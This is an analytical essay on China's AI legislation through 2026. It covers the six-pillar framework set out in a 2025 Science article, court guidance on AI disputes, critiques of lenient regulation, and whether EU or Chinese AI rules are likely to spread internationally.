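- In March 2026 Zhao Leji, who chairs the legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on AI legislation. In the same report Zhao committed the legislature to revising the Road Traffic Safety Law that year, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) noted.
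- On 11 May the government released the 2026 plans of both bodies. Legal 500 reports that AI legislation is in the legislature's plan, as it was in 2025. The State Council's plan went further and called for faster work on a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).
- On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the AI law, the technology site IT之家 reported.
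- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang Ruomeng also promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

China still has no AI law, and the government has not published an official draft. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of the Standing Committee session that ended on 6 November mentions new laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, but none on AI. The committee did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which fits the paper's description of a country that wants to shape global governance while its domestic law is unfinished.

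In October 2026, Zhejiang University's law school and research institutes, with a provincial legislative institute, released version 1.0 of another expert draft. It covers the use of artists' work to train models, responsibility for wrong answers, and help for victims of face-swapped videos. The Scholars' Draft had addressed the first issue in 2024, proposing to allow some training on copyrighted work without permission or payment if developers clearly identified the source. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said that the Zhejiang draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small businesses. Such problems are predictable when rules are added one measure at a time.

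So far, events have mostly followed the phased course. Courts have applied existing law to AI, and the Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026. Agencies have kept adding rules on single subjects, such as content labels and AI companions. Wang Ruomeng's plan to work on a general law and narrower laws at the same time is close to the paper's third recommendation. The main gap is in local experimentation, where driving remains the clearest example.

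This does not show that the paper influenced the government, since China was already issuing separate measures in 2022 and many scholars favour the same sequence. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University recommended sector rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They also proposed moving the rules on algorithm registration and security assessments into higher-ranking law when appropriate. Zhi works at the institute that led the drafting of the Model AI Law, so even there, not everyone agrees that China should enact a comprehensive law immediately.

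## The 2025 policy argument and the influence of rules abroad

The 2024 paper was advice for Chinese legislators. In the *Science* article of October 2025, Zhu and nine co-authors wrote for an international readership and set out what they saw as the strengths of Chinese AI regulation. The article is a policy argument and does not measure what the rules have achieved. At least one author, Zhang Linghan, has a stake in the subject as a drafter of the Scholars' Draft.

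The *Science* article came out when China seemed to be moving away from a national AI law. In its 2025 plan, the State Council no longer promised a draft and referred only to "advancing legislative work", the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. Zhang Linghan responded in two newspaper essays that the approach was evolving rather than stalling. The *Science* article fits that view, since none of the features Xinhua lists in its summary depends on a national AI law.

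### The six pillars

Xinhua summarizes the six pillars as follows:

- **Open-source exemption:** developers can release a model on a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face without filing it with regulators.
- **Research exemption:** a model that serves only academic purposes, and not the public, needs no filing either.
- **Internet courts:** specialized courts handle disputes over new technology, which the authors credit with making the law more efficient.
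- **Research integrity:** China is exploring stricter control of how scientists use AI in their work.
- **Ethics review:** China is also exploring mandatory review for some high-risk AI activities.
- **Staged release:** companies move products from closed tests to real use in steps, as they did with driverless cars.

According to Xinhua, the authors concluded that this system had been "notably effective" in encouraging open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. Xinhua reports no data for either claim. Chinese companies have other reasons to publish their models, such as winning users abroad, so a large number of open models would not show that the exemption caused them. Testing the safety claim would require a record of incidents, preferably one that allowed comparison with other countries.

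The open-source exemption is also less unusual than it sounds. The United States has no federal filing requirement for AI models, so American developers need no exemption, and the EU partially exempts open-source models. China's exemption mostly spares developers a burden that the CAC's own rules could otherwise create. It does not cover public services, so a start-up that builds a public chatbot on an exempt model must still file or register the chatbot.

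The EU's AI Act also exempts models used purely for scientific research. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, pointed this out at an online roundtable in April 2024 and said that China and Europe agree on it. The discussion is recorded in the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law's *Will the EU's AI Act Have a 'Brussels Effect' on China?* (2024).

The open-source exemption has wide support among the Chinese scholars drafting AI laws. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng noted that the Model AI Law and the Scholars' Draft both exempt open-source AI and set special requirements for systems above a certain size. These rules can conflict, since the largest models may also be open, and legislators would have to decide which rule prevails.

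The trial measures of April 2026 made ethics review more concrete, six months after the article appeared. Zhu and the co-authors were right about where policy was heading, but these measures could not have kept risks under control in 2025 because they did not yet exist.

### Internet courts and the 2026 guidance

In an early case, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion was a work of art and that the copyright belonged to the man who had made it, because he had chosen and arranged the prompts. A poet had used the picture as an illustration after removing the signature watermark. Judge Ge Zhu explained the ruling in January 2024 at an earlier session of the Philip K. H. Wong Centre for Chinese Law's series. By then the US Copyright Office had refused to register AI-generated works at least four times.

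At the same session, James Grimmelmann of Cornell University doubted that the two countries differed much, although the contrast makes the Chinese court look quicker to accept new technology. The American applicants had either named the AI as the author or disclosed too little about their own part in the work. The Beijing plaintiff had disclosed the whole process in an infringement suit, and Grimmelmann thought an American court might decide a similar case the same way.

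The Supreme People's Court's guidance of September 2026 is a broader test of what courts can do without an AI law. Yicai Global reports that, under the guidance, anyone who uses a person's voice as training data to generate a recognizable imitation without consent infringes that person's rights. Close relatives can sue over unauthorized digital versions of the dead. Consumers can seek punitive damages if a seller commits fraud by using AI to impersonate a celebrity in a livestream. Using AI to piece together someone's private information from public sources can also invade their privacy.

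The guidance is more lenient toward companies that provide generative AI. If a user makes an infringing video with a public tool, the provider can avoid paying compensation by deleting it promptly after a complaint. Si Yanli, an official at the court, defended this "safe harbor" by arguing that providers cannot foresee what users will type and cannot check every result. Victims therefore have to find the video and complain, while it may already be spreading.

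This supports part of the argument, because Chinese courts did extend existing law to a wide range of AI disputes. It provides little evidence about internet courts in particular. The guidance came from the country's highest court three years after the generative AI rules took effect, which suggests that rulings by specialized courts had not settled the main questions. Supporting the efficiency claim would require figures on how long AI cases take in internet courts and ordinary courts.

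### Openness and the "ready-made blueprint"

Zhu told Xinhua that China's framework and its principles could offer "Chinese wisdom and a ready-made blueprint" for the global governance of AI. Xinhua reported the remark indirectly, so the wording may not be Zhu's. "Chinese wisdom" is a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy.

The description of the framework as "ready-made" is hard to defend, because China had no general AI law in October 2025 and was still exploring two of the six pillars. A government that wanted to copy the framework would also have to decide whether to copy the CAC's filing system, since the exemptions from filing would have no purpose without it. The pillars are also domestic rules. Global governance needs agreements about who inspects AI developers and what happens when a country breaks the rules, and none of the pillars covers this.

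A more modest version of the claim is easier to accept. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eco-Business, presents China's extensive rules as a challenge to the idea that global governance must begin with the rules of the United States and its allies. Other governments can learn from China's experience with filing or labelling without adopting the whole framework.

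In a joint argument quoted by Xinhua, the authors call for "an open future of AI". They argue that frontier AI is advancing quickly and that someone has to enforce standards against recklessness and misuse. This requires national institutions and international governance, which require close cooperation between countries, and that cooperation requires openness.

The last step is the most disputable, partly because "openness" can mean several things. Countries can exchange research and discuss risks openly without publishing their most capable models. Publishing them could help cooperation by letting outsiders examine them. Carme Artigas, who led negotiations over the AI Act, said at the April 2024 roundtable that open-source software lets people detect errors. But published models are harder to control. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at European University Viadrina, said at the same event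 that governments might eventually have to prohibit open release of the most powerful models and require developers to keep them on their own servers.

Some Chinese experts share that worry. In September 2025, a month before the *Science* article, China's most influential AI standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the framework showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. Chinese experts had therefore not agreed that openness and safety go together, although this does not refute Zhu and the co-authors, who also want standards against misuse.

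### The objection that regulation will lag

The leniency that Zhu and the co-authors praise had already drawn criticism. Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the Chinese government has too many interests in AI to regulate it strictly. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. A weak economy and American restrictions on chip exports gave it further reasons to regulate them leniently.

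On this account, China's recent AI rules serve largely to signal to companies and local officials that the central government wants the industry to grow, and they "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". Angela Zhang thought this could give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The danger is that regulators fall behind the technology and act only after accidents or even disasters.

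Local AI laws are some of Zhu's best evidence. Shenzhen and Shanghai both require advance assessment of high-risk AI, but neither explains how to decide which AI is high-risk, so officials can hardly apply the requirement.

Her own account also contains evidence against calling China lenient. She describes it as the first and only country to require a security assessment before the launch of generative AI services that can shape public opinion. Both claims can be true if officials are strict about some risks and relaxed about others. Angela Zhang thinks the main motive for the early rules was fear of losing control over public discourse. A chatbot could meet officials' demands on public discourse and still give dangerous medical advice.

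She wrote before the *Science* article, and Xinhua reports no answer to her from Zhu or the co-authors. Other Chinese scholars have made arguments that could serve as a reply. In an interview published by Fudan University, Yao Xu said that a rushed law may itself fail to keep pace with AI and have limited effect. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties gives this some support. At the April 2024 roundtable, Zhang Linghan argued that some uses, such as self-driving cars, may become less risky as people use them and data accumulates. Heavy restrictions at the start could prevent that learning.

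Zhang Linghan's argument works best for frequent, limited harms. Regulators can change the rules for test cars as they learn from minor collisions, although someone suffers from the early mistakes. They cannot safely learn this way about an accident that might kill thousands of people.

The staged release pillar comes closest to answering Angela Zhang, because it lets regulators find problems before many people are exposed to them. But it conflicts with the open-source exemption, because nobody can withdraw a model, as a city can withdraw a test car, once thousands of people have downloaded it. Developers can still delay or limit a release, and in September 2026 AI Safety in China reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

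The same newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had warned of risks from loss of control and from AI in biology. A month earlier, it had reported that risk indices compiled by the consultancy Concordia AI had risen severalfold. So Chinese regulators have noticed the kind of danger Angela Zhang described, but warnings alone don't show that they have kept up with it, because that depends on what they require of developers.

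### The conditions for a Brussels effect

Chinese regulation can be a blueprint only if other countries adopt it. Most research on how digital rules spread is about the Brussels effect. Zhu is not known to have commented publicly on that effect or on regulatory competition, in which governments use rules to give their own industries or legal systems an advantage.

Anu Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect has five conditions, which Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, sets out:

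1. The EU market is large enough that companies want to enter it.
2. The EU has the capacity to write rules and enforce them.
3. Its rules are strict enough that a company that follows them will probably satisfy other countries' rules too.
4. The target of regulation is inelastic. Almada takes this to mean that regulation does not greatly change demand, while others stress that companies cannot escape the rules by moving their business elsewhere.
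5. The product is non-divisible, meaning that a separate version for Europe would be impractical or too expensive.

Companies that follow EU rules worldwide may then lobby other governments to adopt similar laws. The standard example is data protection, where Apple, Google and other companies applied much of the EU's regulation globally.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected something similar for AI. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply EU rules outside the EU, and that the EU could have unusual influence by being the first to define in practice what trustworthy AI requires.

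Almada doubts that the AI Act will match the influence of EU data protection law, partly because the Act may not be stricter than other countries' laws. Almada and Radu (2024) had made this argument in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, citing the EU's limited powers to regulate fundamental rights. A company that followed the Act could still break the law elsewhere. Many governments also lack the experts to run such a complicated system, and some want their own rules for reasons of digital sovereignty. Companies that dislike the Act may lobby against copies of it.

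Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, puts more weight on divisibility, meaning how easily a product can be split by country. Social networks are hard to split because their value comes from connecting everyone. AI applications are easier to adapt, and customers can often replace one model with another. A company selling software that screens job applicants could add the EU's logging and oversight functions for European employers and sell a simpler version elsewhere.

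This argument is more convincing for applications than for the models behind them, because training a separate model for Europe is expensive. Copyright may be the best example. Hacker said at the roundtable that a model trained in Beijing must respect EU authors' objections to the use of their work if the developer offers it in Europe. A developer might then exclude those works from training, which would affect users everywhere. Artigas was more cautious, saying that the Act does not directly address copyright in generative AI and that copyright law is territorial.

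Crum also thinks the Act is difficult to copy because so much of it is procedural. It leaves many standards for later and divides supervision, which is mostly national for high-risk systems and central for general-purpose models. Crum expects "experimentalist governance" instead, in which countries try different rules, watch each other's results and copy what seems to work.

The early evidence is mixed. In March 2025 Almada listed Colorado's AI law and a Brazilian bill as possible cases of EU influence, while South Korea and Japan had avoided the stricter parts of the Act and China had largely followed its own approach. Almada and Crum both wrote before most of the Act applied, so their arguments are predictions. Nobody can test Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction about high-risk systems until the Act's duties for those systems begin.

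For China, Shen Weixing offered a different explanation of how EU rules spread. He accepted that the size of the EU market had led Chinese and American companies to comply with EU data protection law. But he thought the AI Act's wider influence would depend on whether it met other countries' needs, including those of their industries. If it did, Shen said, the credit should go to the consensus it captured rather than to a Brussels effect.

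Shen's account describes legislators better than companies, which may follow EU rules just to keep their European customers. It is also hard to test, because whenever a country adopts a rule, one can say afterwards that the rule met a local need. Comparing dates helps somewhat. China's generative AI rules took effect a year before the AI Act did, and its labelling rules applied almost a year before the EU's transparency duties. Chinese regulators could have read the EU's drafts, but they were not copying a European system already in operation.

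*Implementation Pressures and the Regulatory Spillover of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a Chinese paper, reaches a conclusion close to Shen's. It argues that the Act has limited appeal as a complete template because the Act is complex and Europe's AI industry and market are relatively weak. It advises China to borrow particular tools, such as phased implementation and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision.

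### Whether Chinese rules could spread

The same conditions make it unlikely that companies will carry Chinese rules abroad. China has a huge market and a capable regulator, but many foreign AI services are absent from the Chinese market. Angela Zhang notes that in 2023 the authorities stopped Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT on their platforms, and that Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Companies kept out of China have no Chinese compliance system to use elsewhere. Chinese open models do reach users abroad, but developers can publish them without filing, so the filing rules need not spread with them.

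*Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) compares China's 13-point plan for global AI governance, published in July 2025, with an American plan released three days earlier. China proposed that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, take a leading role in AI standards. The United States wanted to export its AI technology to allies and showed little interest in common rules. Angela Zhang pointed out in 2024 that many other AI initiatives came from groups that exclude China, such as the G7 and the OECD, so China has to rely heavily on the UN and standards bodies.

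Competition could limit all three powers. Su and Shen advised China to seek a leading position in that competition while staying in line with the global consensus. Mok observes that many countries now want their own language models and control over their own data. A government that wants these things has as much reason to refuse a Chinese blueprint as a European one. It might still accept a technical standard, as the EU reportedly did with the China-led standard on data quality.
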